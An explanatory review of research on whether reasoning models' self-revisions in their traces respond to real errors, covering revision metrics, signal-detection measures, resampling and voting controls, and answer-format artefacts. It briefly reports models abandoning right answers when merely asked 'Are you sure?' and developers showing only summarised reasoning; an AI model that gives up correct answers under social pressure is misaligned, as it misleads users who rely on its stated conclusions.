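# Whether reasoning models' revisions track their actual errors

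## Reasoning models, their traces and what counts as a revision

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI, in its developer documentation, describes such models as using "internal reasoning tokens before producing a response", where a token is a word or part of one. Researchers call the working a reasoning trace. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it rarely goes straight from question to answer. The model tries a method, drops it, recomputes a number, states an answer and then checks it. A revision is a change to a step, an approach or an answer that the model has already written. A check that leaves the earlier material unchanged is a confirmation, whether that material was right or wrong.

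How closely a model's revisions track its actual errors matters to anyone who reads the trace to decide whether to trust the answer.

### How training on checkable answers lengthens the trace

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the process in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers a model named R1-Zero. The method is reinforcement learning: the model makes attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek chose problems whose answers a program can verify, such as competition mathematics and coding tasks. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The rule gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in their proper places, and for nothing else. Training then compared the reward of each attempt, *r*, with the rewards of its group:

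*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignoring the credit for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the four right attempts and lowers it for the other twelve. If all sixteen attempts fail, the question contributes nothing to training.

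The score applies to the whole attempt. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for *Nature*, points out that dead ends in a successful trace get the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. So do doubts and checks. A successful trace gets the same reward whether the model makes no mistakes, makes one and recovers, or re-checks its work six times needlessly. The reward can therefore encourage re-checking if that improves the odds of a right final answer, but it doesn't indicate where a mistake occurred.

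Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, went from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

### Why "wait" is persuasive

The traces also came to contain more phrases that sound like second thoughts. DeepSeek counted ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one much-discussed passage, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

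The passage doesn't establish that the model had noticed anything, though a person who says "wait" in the middle of a sum usually has. The algebra that DeepSeek printed from before the "wait" is correct, and the new attempt starts with the same step as the old one, squaring both sides. DeepSeek cut some lines in between, however, so those may have contained a mistake. The word counts aren't much stronger evidence. The list includes "but" and "however", and the surge in "wait" came at about the time when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length and responses suddenly got longer.

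In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied where the word "wait" comes from by following it through the training histories of open models. Across 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from models which hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. But 13 of 14 models that learned from ready-made reasoning traces started using the word. So "wait" is at least partly a stylistic habit that models learn from their training text. It may still be meaningful, since a model may also learn when to use it, and a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait".

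### One slip, taken apart

Here is an invented example. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 150 pencils. How many remain? A model writes:

1. 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4.
2. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the school has 398 pencils.
3. 398 − 150 = 248, so 248 pencils remain.
4. Wait, that doesn't look right.
5. Let me multiply another way: 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which makes 408.
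6. I carried a 1 instead of a 2 in 17 × 4. It should be 68.
7. So 340 + 68 = 408, and 408 − 150 = 258. The answer is 258.

The slip is in line 2. Line 3 contains a candidate answer, meaning any answer to the whole question that appears in the trace, whether or not the model keeps it. The rest has five parts, though it reads like a single act of self-correction.

One of them, the internal signal, does not appear in the text. For the model to respond to the slip itself, its internal state after "58" must differ in some way from the state "68" would have produced. Researchers look for this signal with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as correctness from the model's internal states, or with measures of how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is. Line 4 is the trigger, where the model stops going forward. Line 5 is the check, whose result depends on whether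 the earlier step was right. Line 6 is the diagnosis, and line 7 is the repair, which replaces the wrong number with the right one and carries the correction through to the answer.

Each part can occur without the next. The internal state might encode that 58 is wrong while the model continues to 248 and stops. The trigger can also fire without an error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labelled how the steps of a trace comment on one another. It found that 45.6% of the steps that three reasoning models doubted or rejected were correct, as judged by another language model.

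A trigger may not lead to a real check either. The model could write "Wait, let me double-check: 340 plus 58 is 398, yes", which repeats the correct addition but doesn't check the incorrect multiplication. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by where it appears in the trace. A "wait" before the jump in the model's probability for the answer tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while one after the jump mostly introduces a double-check or a restatement.

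A real check can still end without a diagnosis. After line 5 the model has two totals, 398 and 408, and it could pick either without saying why they differ. It could also diagnose the error and then not use the diagnosis. *AhaPro* (2026), a framework that separates reflective wording from substantive revision, reports a similar pattern across eleven models, called "discovered but not adopted", in which the model reaches a better state of reasoning and then continues without using it.

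The middle parts of a revision can also be missing. Without line 6, the answer still comes out right. If the model skipped lines 4 to 6 and did the problem again, it would probably still get the right answer, because a model that makes this slip one time in five will usually avoid it on a second attempt. So a change from a wrong answer to a right one doesn't prove that the model detected its error. Anyone can confirm the claim in line 6 that 17 × 4 is 68, but not its claim about the carried 1, because lines 1 to 3 show no carrying.

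### Three things to count

Studies of revision reach different conclusions partly because they count different events. The smallest is a corrected step, like the change from 58 to 68. Lee and colleagues work at this level, cutting 1,260 traces into steps, sometimes smaller than a sentence, and drawing labelled links between them. The labels mark the start of a check on an earlier step, doubt, a contradiction or explicit correction, and a switch from one plan to another, which researchers call backtracking. By their count, reasoning models check an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and a final answer 6.1 times.

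A larger change is to switch approach, which in the pencil problem would mean giving up on multiplication and, say, adding 24 seventeen times. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a language model as a judge to find places where a trace abandons its first strategy for a different one. They found such shifts in 6.31% of more than a million traces, most of them from small models, and in under 5% of those from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their procedure counted a shift only if the trace contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually", so it missed changes of approach made without one. A change of approach also need not involve an error, since the first method may be correct but slow.

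The last unit is a changed answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, extracted every candidate answer from the traces of eight models and compared each with the one before. The answer can stay right, stay wrong without changing, or change from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. In more than 90% of the pairs, the answer did not change. This unit is the easiest to score, because a program can mark each answer, but it misses any revision made before the first candidate answer. If the model had caught its slip at the end of line 2, the trace would contain a corrected step but no changed answer.

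So a reasoning model can check its work constantly and still hardly ever change its conclusions. Automated labels can also disagree with expert labels about whether revisions have become more common. When Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from a model before and after reinforcement learning, the revision rate based on the experts' labels rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. On the same sentences, the rate based on labels from one of two language-model judges fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

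### Who asks for the revision, and what the model learns from being asked

In the pencil example, the model doubts itself within one trace. Many experiments instead let the model finish and then send a second prompt asking it to look again. This is a different test because the second prompt supplies the trigger for revision, whether the answer is right or wrong, and leaves only the later parts of the revision to the model. Within a trace, the model has to supply the trigger itself.

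Revisions also differ in whether the model receives outside information about its first answer. Revision without such information is intrinsic self-correction. Externally informed revision uses something outside the model's own judgment, such as a failed software test, a verdict from another program, or an oracle label (the known correct answer, used to tell the model when to revise or stop). Whether the model has outside information is a separate question from whether it revises within a trace or after a second prompt. A model that runs code mid-trace and reads an error message has outside information without a second prompt, while a second prompt that only says "please check your work" provides none.

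d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro re-ran problems with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider", and in a follow-up tried a version stating that "something is not right". They call the resulting revisions extrinsic because the cue came from outside the model. Neither cue carried information about correctness, since the model got it whether or not its first answer was right. But the second cue asserts that something is wrong, and a model inclined to agree with whatever it reads may give up a right answer because of it.

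### Because of the error, or merely alongside it

A model might revise more often in traces that contain mistakes because the mistakes trigger revisions, or because hard problems lead to both. In the second case, the model might write "wait" whenever its reasoning becomes long or unfamiliar, without detecting a particular error. Counting revisions in wrong and right traces can't distinguish between these explanations.

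Changing only the error in a fixed problem separates the error's effect from that of the problem's difficulty. Kou and colleagues gave a model two versions of a solution's opening steps, identical except for an arithmetic error planted in one, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the open model OLMo-3 7B wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Difficulty can't explain that gap, so at least here the error itself makes "wait" more likely. But after reinforcement learning the word also follows a quarter of the correct openings. If one step in twenty were wrong and those rates held throughout a trace, only about 13% of the "waits" would follow a wrong step. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, not the model's own, and doesn't measure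 how many wrong answers the model goes on to correct or how many right ones it spoils.

This suggests a provisional definition of "monitoring" as sensitivity to one's own errors that guides what one does next. A model isn't monitoring in this sense if its internal states register an error but this never affects the trace. A model that redoes every sum twice may get good results, but it isn't monitoring either, because it would do the same if it had made no mistake. People could reasonably disagree about how much sensitivity should be required.

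### Which models researchers can study

Nearly all of this work needs the full trace, which the makers of closed models generally don't publish. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), OpenAI has shown users only summaries since its o1 model, and Anthropic and Google have followed with redacted or rewritten reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the raw trace of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now.

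A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace because it may omit false starts and re-checks that change nothing, both of which a study of revision has to count. Probes require access to a model's internal states, which outsiders have only when the developer releases the weights. With a closed model, researchers can still send a second prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Comparing answers with and without reasoning is difficult because experimenters may not be able to get an unrevised answer to use as a baseline. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six models through their makers' interfaces and found that requests for a direct answer still triggered hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of queries, depending on the model and the question set. The lowest reasoning setting removed hidden reasoning almost completely from GPT-6 Astra on one set of questions, but in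 Claude Opus 5.5 it only reduced the share of queries with hidden reasoning from 77.6% to 22.8%. Gemini 4 Argon did not accept the setting.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the inferences a study can support depend on how much the researchers know about the model. Here the evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, many of them small or more than a year old, and the strongest current systems may behave differently. But Lee and colleagues found that the traces of separately trained reasoning models resemble one another in structure far more than those of the ordinary models behind them, and they expect other reasoning models to fit the pattern. That is a reasonable guess about structure but a weaker guide to error sensitivity, since two models could check their work equally often and still differ greatly in how often the checks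 fall on a mistake.

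## How to measure whether revisions fall on errors

Most published measures of revision compare a model's answers before and after it revises. The calculation is the same whether the "before" answer is the first candidate answer in a trace or the model's reply to a first prompt.

### The table of answer changes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and then reconsiders all 1,000 answers. Each question falls into one of five rows. The counts are invented.

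| First answer | Later answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | 760 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 30 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 130 |

Many studies merge the last two rows. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, reports four outcomes and puts all wrong answers that stay wrong in one category. Merging the rows doesn't affect measured accuracy, but it hides 30 of the 70 changes that this model made to wrong answers. A study of error detection needs to count changes from one wrong answer to another, because the model still revised an answer that was wrong.

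The table assumes that each question has one right answer, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong. It also misses revisions that don't change the answer. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which the model discards a geometry argument, builds another one and arrives at the same 28 degrees. The table puts that question in the first row, with the questions on which the model revised nothing.

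### Repairs, spoils and the break-even point

The repair rate, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that become right, which here is 40/200, or 20%. The spoil rate, *s*, is the share of right answers that become wrong: 40/800, or 5%. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, the model holds on to *a*(1 − *s*) and picks up (1 − *a*)*r* from the answers that were wrong:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

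In the example this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, so accuracy hasn't moved. Revision breaks even when the gains equal the losses:

(1 − *a*)*r* = *as*

This can also be written as *r*/*s* = *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains if it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 80%, the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoil rate, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. A more accurate model has to be more selective about what it changes because more of its answers are already right.

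Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same equation with different names for its terms. Their Critique Score is *r*, and their Confidence Level is 1 − *s*, the share of right answers that the model keeps. They tested eleven models by asking each question again after the first answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.2% of its right ones. The ratio of those two rates is about 7.5, but at that starting accuracy it needed to be 14.6 to avoid losing accuracy, and the model fell to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B spoiled more of its right answers (8.3%) but also repaired more of its wrong ones (44.9%), a ratio of about 5.4. Starting from 71.0%, it needed only 2.4, and its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

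Other work uses different names for these two rates. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) distinguishes correction from corruption, and cites a study by Liu and Meng, who call the rates Error Correction Rate and Error Introduction Rate. Some studies also divide by a different total, which is a more serious problem. Bilal and colleagues report a wrong-to-correct flip rate and a correct-to-wrong flip rate, both as shares of all answers. In the notation here these are (1 − *a*)*r* and *as*. Both would be 4% in the example, although the repair rate is 20% and the spoil rate is 5%. Subtracting the correct-to-wrong rate from the wrong-to-correct rate gives the change in accuracy, but a reader can't compare a 4% flip rate with another study's 20% repair rate without knowing *a*.

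Bilal and colleagues count changes both in individual solutions and in the answer chosen by vote. Their method generates eight solutions to each problem, has the model rewrite, criticise and correct each one several times, and takes the most common final answer. For some models and some rounds, the corrections to individual solutions did more harm than good, even though the method raised the accuracy of the vote overall. This can happen when the spoiled solutions are scattered across problems, so that the other solutions to each problem outvote them. The same revisions can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on whether one scores individual solutions or the vote.

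### Hits and false alarms

Net gain is a poor measure of where changes fall. In the example, 70 of the 110 changes (64%) fall on wrong answers, though only 20% of the answers are wrong. If the model had picked 110 answers at random, about 22 would have been wrong. The changes are concentrated on errors, but accuracy stays the same because the 40 spoils cancel the 40 repairs and the other 30 changes replace one wrong answer with another.

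The 64% is informative only when compared with the 20%. Lee and colleagues found that just over half of the steps that reasoning models doubted or rejected were wrong, and interpreting that result also requires knowing how many steps were wrong overall. It would be impressive if one step in ten were wrong, but not if half were.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate in this way. A change to a wrong answer counts as a hit, and a change to a right answer counts as a false alarm. The hit rate here is 70/200, or 35%, and the false-alarm rate is 40/800, or 5%. The theory assumes that each answer produces some internal level of doubt, that this level varies along a bell curve, and that the curve for wrong answers sits higher than the curve for right ones. The model changes an answer when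 the level passes a threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. *z*(0.35) is −0.39 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d*′ is about 1.26. A *d*′ of zero would mean the model changes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

*d*′ is useful because it separates sensitivity from the general readiness to change answers, which the theory treats as the position of the threshold. Yang and colleagues showed why this matters when they gave Llama 3 8B three kinds of second prompt on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so the hit rate equals the repair rate. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's rates with the formulas above.

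| Second prompt | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | *d*′ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 29.8% | 14.0% | 0.55 | +2.5 points |
| Suggests the answer is probably right | 8.9% | 3.9% | 0.42 | +0.9 points |
| Asks "Are you sure?" | 62.3% | 45.4% | 0.43 | −4.8 points |

Depending on the prompt's wording, the model abandons between 4% and 45% of its right answers, while *d*′ stays around 0.4 to 0.55. With "Are you sure?", the model corrects seven times as many errors as with the reassuring prompt, but it does so by changing more answers of both kinds, right and wrong, and is no better at telling which answers are errors.

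In an extreme case from the same work, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model only on examples in which the first answer was wrong. On BoolQ, the model then corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but also changed 98.7% of its right ones, so its *d*′ was close to zero. Its accuracy dropped from 58.8% to 41.5%.

A difference in *d*′ between two models may reflect their skill at the task rather than how well they judge their own answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied signal detection theory to three models' confidence ratings. They argue that how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on how good the model is at the task. They studied ratings on two-way classification tasks, not revisions, but there is no obvious reason the problem wouldn't apply to revisions too. Comparisons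 of *d*′ are safest on the same questions and at similar accuracy.

### Finding an error and fixing it

To repair an error, a system must change its answer, and the new answer must be right. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) therefore splits the repair rate and the spoil rate into two factors each. The repair rate is the share of wrong claims that the system flags, multiplied by the share of flagged wrong claims that it corrects. The spoil rate is the share of right claims that it flags, multiplied by the share of flagged right claims that it makes wrong. In the example, 35% of wrong answers change and 57% of those changes succeed, which gives the 20% repair rate.

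The split shows how detection could improve with no effect on accuracy. If the model doesn't know a fact, flagging its wrong claim only prompts another guess. The paper makes this point about obscure chemical identities, where an unaided second guess has almost no chance of being right.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured error detection and error correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. If both Claude figures refer to the same errors, the model corrected at least 19 in every 100 errors without identifying them as errors. These make up about two-thirds of its corrections. The model may have detected more errors than it reported, or it may simply have answered again and done better the second time.

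A good error signal doesn't guarantee a useful gain either. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) describe a hypothetical model with 74% accuracy whose revisions correct 28% of its wrong answers and spoil 96% of its right ones. Its confidence scores are a decent error signal, since a randomly chosen wrong answer scores lower than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time. Even with the best possible confidence threshold, revising only the answers that score below it raises accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

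### What answering again would do by itself

A model that never judged its first answer could produce any of these numbers. The right comparison is a resampling baseline, the set of answer changes expected if the model simply answered each question a second time. The derivation below applies elementary probability to invented questions, and its figures don't come from any published study.

Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at a question, each correct with probability *p*. The chance that the first is wrong and the second right is (1 − *p*)*p*, the same as the chance that the first is right and the second wrong. Blind re-answering therefore produces as many repairs (wrong to right) as spoils (right to wrong) on average, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions.

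But the rates will usually differ. Suppose 500 questions have *p* = 0.9, another 500 have *p* = 0.5, and every question has two possible answers.

- The first attempts get 450 + 250 = 700 right and 300 wrong.
- Wrong answers that become right: 500 × 0.09 + 500 × 0.25 = 170.
- Right answers that become wrong: also 170.
- The repair rate is 170/300, or 57%, and the spoil rate is 170/700, or 24%.

This model cannot detect its own errors, yet it changes its wrong answers more than twice as often as its right ones, with a *d*′ of about 0.86, while its accuracy stays at 70%. This happens because most of its wrong answers are on questions where its answers vary, and a second attempt is most likely to change those answers.

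More generally, blind re-answering gives *r*/*s* = *a*/(1 − *a*), which is exactly the break-even ratio. This gives some reason to doubt that the model in the first table was detecting its errors, since it repaired 20% and spoiled 5% from a starting accuracy of 80%. Blind re-answering can reproduce that whole table. Suppose the model always gets 720 of the questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to another 120. On the remaining 160 it is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of four wrong answers with equal probability. Two independent attempts then yield, on average, 40 repairs, 40 spoils and 30 changes from one wrong answer to another. The *d*′ of 1.26 therefore describes the changes accurately but is not evidence of error detection.

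In a real revision, the model can see its first attempt, so its second answer isn't independent of the first. The simplest form of dependence is inertia, where the model sometimes keeps its first answer and otherwise answers afresh. If it keeps nine answers in ten regardless of whether they are right, repairs and spoils both fall to a tenth of what they would be if it always answered afresh, and the ratio between them stays the same. A low spoil rate can therefore reflect inertia rather than an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

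The baseline also helps interpret a summary score that Yang and colleagues propose for comparing models with different starting accuracies. They assume that a model with starting accuracy *a* never repairs more than a share *a* of its wrong answers and never keeps less than a share *a* of its right ones. The new accuracy must then fall between *a*² and 2*a* − *a*², and the score is the model's position in that range. But if all questions were equally hard, blind re-answering would also repair a share *a* of the wrong answers and keep a share *a* of the right ones. A model that could find and fix most of its errors might well exceed the assumed upper limit.

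Yang and colleagues write that their results support the assumption, but at least one result falls below the lower limit. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo started at 85.0% and kept only 81.7% of its right answers. Blind re-answering would keep at least a share *a* of them on average (here 85.0%), whatever the mix of questions. Being asked again seems to have led the model to drop right answers that it would have given on a fresh attempt. It may have treated the repeated question as a sign that it was wrong.

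### Controls

Since blind re-answering produces equal numbers of repairs and spoils, a natural first test is whether the two counts differ by more than chance. The standard choice is McNemar's test, which ignores questions where correctness didn't change and treats the rest as fair coin tosses. With 50 repairs and 30 spoils, a gap at least that large would come up by chance about 3% of the time. With 5 and 3, the same proportion, it would come up 73% of the time. So a study of a strong model that rarely changes its answers may need thousands of questions to reach a conclusion. If researchers sample each question several times, they also have to group the results by question, because repeated attempts at the same question aren't independent.

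A significant surplus of repairs shows that the later answers are better, but not why. The model may have written more the second time, or the first attempt may have left it with useful intermediate results. To control for length, researchers can give the model a fresh attempt at the same question, with the same number of tokens as the revision but without the first answer. For a revision within a trace, they can count the tokens the model wrote after its first candidate answer and give a fresh attempt the same number. If the fresh attempts do as well as the revisions, the experiment provides no evidence that the model made use of its earlier mistakes.

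The fresh attempt can also do better than the revision. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models which of their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones, so the models didn't have to find the errors themselves. The paper argues that if their ability to correct were intact, they should fix the flagged answers at least as often as under a "reshuffle baseline". Most of the models did so less often. The paper attributes this to confidence in the first answer, which the feedback often fails to overcome. This suggests that leaving a wrong answer in view can make it harder for a model to reach the right one.

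Telling a model that its answer is wrong can improve accuracy even if the model doesn't reconsider its reasoning, because on a yes-or-no question it can just switch to the other answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, tested this kind of feedback as a control. It replaced the hints in its main experiment with a bare statement that the previous answer was incorrect and a request to answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some came from incidental changes on multiple-choice and two-way questions.

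The remaining control is majority voting with equal compute. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) argues for this comparison. The researcher uses the compute that revision would take to generate independent attempts, then picks the most common answer. Voting improves accuracy without checking any answer for errors. In the example with 500 easier and 500 harder questions, the majority of three attempts is right 97.2% of the time on the easier ones and still 50% on the harder ones, so overall accuracy rises from 70% to 73.6%. A revision procedure that uses as much compute as three attempts has to exceed 73.6% accuracy to be worth using.

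Bilal and colleagues' revision method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 to 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a majority vote over eight attempts. But the vote used eight calls to the model per problem, while the revision method used 104 by their description of the procedure. They acknowledge that they did not scale the vote up to the same amount of computation. When they removed the step in which the model criticises its own solution, the method still reached 55.6%. The written criticism therefore did not produce most of the gain, although the model could still have noticed errors while rewriting.

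None of these controls can rule out error detection, because a model might detect errors reliably but fail to fix them, and its accuracy would then look no better than blind re-answering. One way to check for this is to run two independent attempts on every question, tabulate all five outcomes, and compare that table with the one for revisions. If the model moves from one wrong answer to another far more often when revising than independent attempts do, but keeps its right answers, it is responding to its errors even though it can't fix them.

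### When only the format improves

All of the above assumes that the program can read the answers. Usually the program looks for a marker, such as a line beginning with four hash signs, and scores the response as wrong if it can't find one. A model that solves the problem but runs out of tokens before writing the marker therefore gets no credit. If it then writes the marker on the second attempt, the table records a repair, even if its answer never changed.

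Chen and colleagues measured how much of the apparent effect of revision comes from this. They had Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, review their own answers on mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. They then split each change in accuracy into three parts that add up exactly:

- changes in correctness where the program could read both answers
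- gains where it could read only the second answer
- losses where it could read only the first answer

The largest gain in the main results was 14.5 percentage points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Only 0.7 of those points came from questions where the program could read both answers. The other 13.8 came from questions where it could not read the first answer, which made up about a fifth of the total. Gemma 4 never changed a readable answer on any of its three question sets, yet its accuracy on MMLU rose by 4 points.

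The artefact can also make revision look harmful. In an early version of the experiment, the review prompt invited long rewrites that often hit the token limit before giving a second answer. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on MMLU by revising under those prompts, but gained 8.0 with shorter instructions and more tokens. Changes between readable answers contributed almost nothing to the loss and slightly reduced the gain. For the smallest model on science questions, however, such changes account for most of the loss under the improved prompts. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that the format part of the effect tracks the total in every such comparison.

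A model could change its mind and fix its formatting at the same time, and the three-way split would attribute the whole improvement to format. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the reasoning that the models had already written, before and after revision, and forced each model to finish it with a valid answer, such as a single option letter. In the cases where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect among readable answers. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the 0.7 points among readable answers. Some of the unreadable answers may therefore have improved in substance, or the forced ending may itself have helped the model settle on an answer.

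A cruder check gave a similar result. For the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the researchers appended "Therefore, my final answer is" to the first responses that the program couldn't read. The model completed 63.5% of them correctly, whereas two full rounds of review had recovered only 19.2%. On two other question sets, however, the full review recovered more than the appended phrase did, so format repair doesn't fully explain the recoveries there.

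On TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, the 4-billion-parameter model still gained 3.0 points from changes between readable answers. The two smallest models changed readable answers fairly often and mostly for the worse.

Chen and colleagues ran the Qwen models with thinking mode off, so these figures describe prompted review rather than revision within a reasoning trace. Long outputs are more likely to hit a token limit, though. When Chen's team tried two much larger models through a free public service, the program failed to read 22% to 49% of the first answers, depending on the model and the question set. One of those models, Tencent's Hy3, appeared to gain 27.5 points on MMLU from reviewing its work, but it changed none of its answers on the questions where both answers were readable.

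## The dispute over correcting reasoning without outside feedback

The argument over whether language models can correct their own reasoning began in 2023, before most researchers used the controls described above. Self-Refine, a method from that year, has a model answer a question, then repeatedly criticise and rewrite its answer. Reflexion carries written feedback from one attempt to the next. RCI prompts the model to find problems in its answer and then improve it. The developers of these methods reported large gains, such as about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonsenseQA for RCI. All three methods rely on the assumption that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid.

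### The 2023 result

Huang, Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. None of these is a reasoning model, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, wrote feedback, and then answered again with the feedback available. They then repeated the review and revision once. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the known correct answer (the oracle label). In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

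| Model and questions | First answer | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
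| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

With oracle labels, accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer. The gains therefore don't measure the model's own judgment. The repair rates aren't very impressive either. GPT-4 got 36 of 200 CommonsenseQA questions wrong and fixed 7 when it had to try those again. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers on that test, but each question has five options, and trying two of the other four at random would fix 50%.

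Without labels, no score rose above that of the first answers, but some of the drops are more convincing than others. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonsenseQA sets, whereas the other models answered 200 questions from each. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo had three fewer correct answers on GSM8K and two fewer on CommonsenseQA, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 had 13 fewer on GSM8K. It started with only nine wrong answers, so even if it corrected all nine and changed 22 others from right to wrong, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

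Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its answers, and when it changed one, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They suggest that results are worse on CommonsenseQA because its wrong options often look relevant, so a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them. More generally, they argue that if the first prompt is well designed, the first answer is already about the best the model can give, and the review prompt can only move the model away from it.

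The scores alone don't rule out that the models could detect some errors. At 95.5% accuracy, GPT-4 would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changed right ones to wrong to keep its score from falling. But answering again without seeing the first answer would have left accuracy unchanged on average, and GPT-3.5 lost 38 points on CommonsenseQA in one round, so the review prompt itself must have lowered accuracy.

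### More attempts and better first prompts

Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, but not with the three-step procedure. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses. This was better than the 76.7% scored by a single response, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

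Another objection was that Self-Refine's developers had used an unclear first prompt in one of their tests. The task was to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the first answers included 81.8% of the concepts, and revising them lowered the share to 75.1%.

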